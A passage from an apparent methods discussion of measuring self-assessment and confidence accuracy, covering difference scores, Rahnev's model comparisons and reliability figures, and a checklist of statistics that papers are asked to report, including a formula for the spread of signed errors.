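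Edwards argues that a difference score contains nothing that isn't already in the two numbers behind it, so a model that keeps both numbers can test whatever the difference is supposed to show. This is a reply to researchers who defend difference scores because they consider the gap between two things a concept in its own right. The argument is convincing when signed error is used to explain behaviour. It matters less when the question is how much more one randomly assigned group overestimates than another, because the difference between their average errors answers that.

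More elaborate models also have problems. Rahnev tested two models of the errors in people's confidence. One assumes that random noise affects people's confidence but not their choices, and the other assumes that people are unsure how reliable their own impressions are. Both have explicit assumptions and can combine easy and hard questions in one analysis. But across people, the measures from the two models were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.15, 0.03 and 0.06 in three datasets.

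The ratio of meta-d' to d' is also not very stable over time. With 400 answers a day, its reliability from one day to another was only 0.42, compared with 0.75 for the simple difference between average confidence in right and wrong answers. Rahnev cautions that the simple difference may be more reliable partly because it reflects task performance, which was itself stable, and that the result comes from one dataset.

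Simple indices are the better starting point for a 20-question test with a chatbot, because the models need more answers than that and most of them require two-choice questions. The models are worth using when the aim is to measure how well people use the evidence they have, and when each person gives at least 100 answers.

Readers can check either kind of analysis more easily if a paper reports the following for each group:

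- the average and standard deviation of the scores and of the estimates, and the correlation between them
- signed and unsigned error, with the direction of subtraction stated
- the exact wording and timing of the self-assessment question, and any payment rule
- how many people the researchers excluded, and how many had no AUC
- each person's answers and confidence ratings, as public data.

The first item alone is enough to recover the spread of the signed errors:

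standard deviation of signed errors = √(s² + t² − 2rst)

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores, t is the standard deviation of the estimates, and r is the correlation between the scores and the estimates. *Unskilled and unaware* reports all three.
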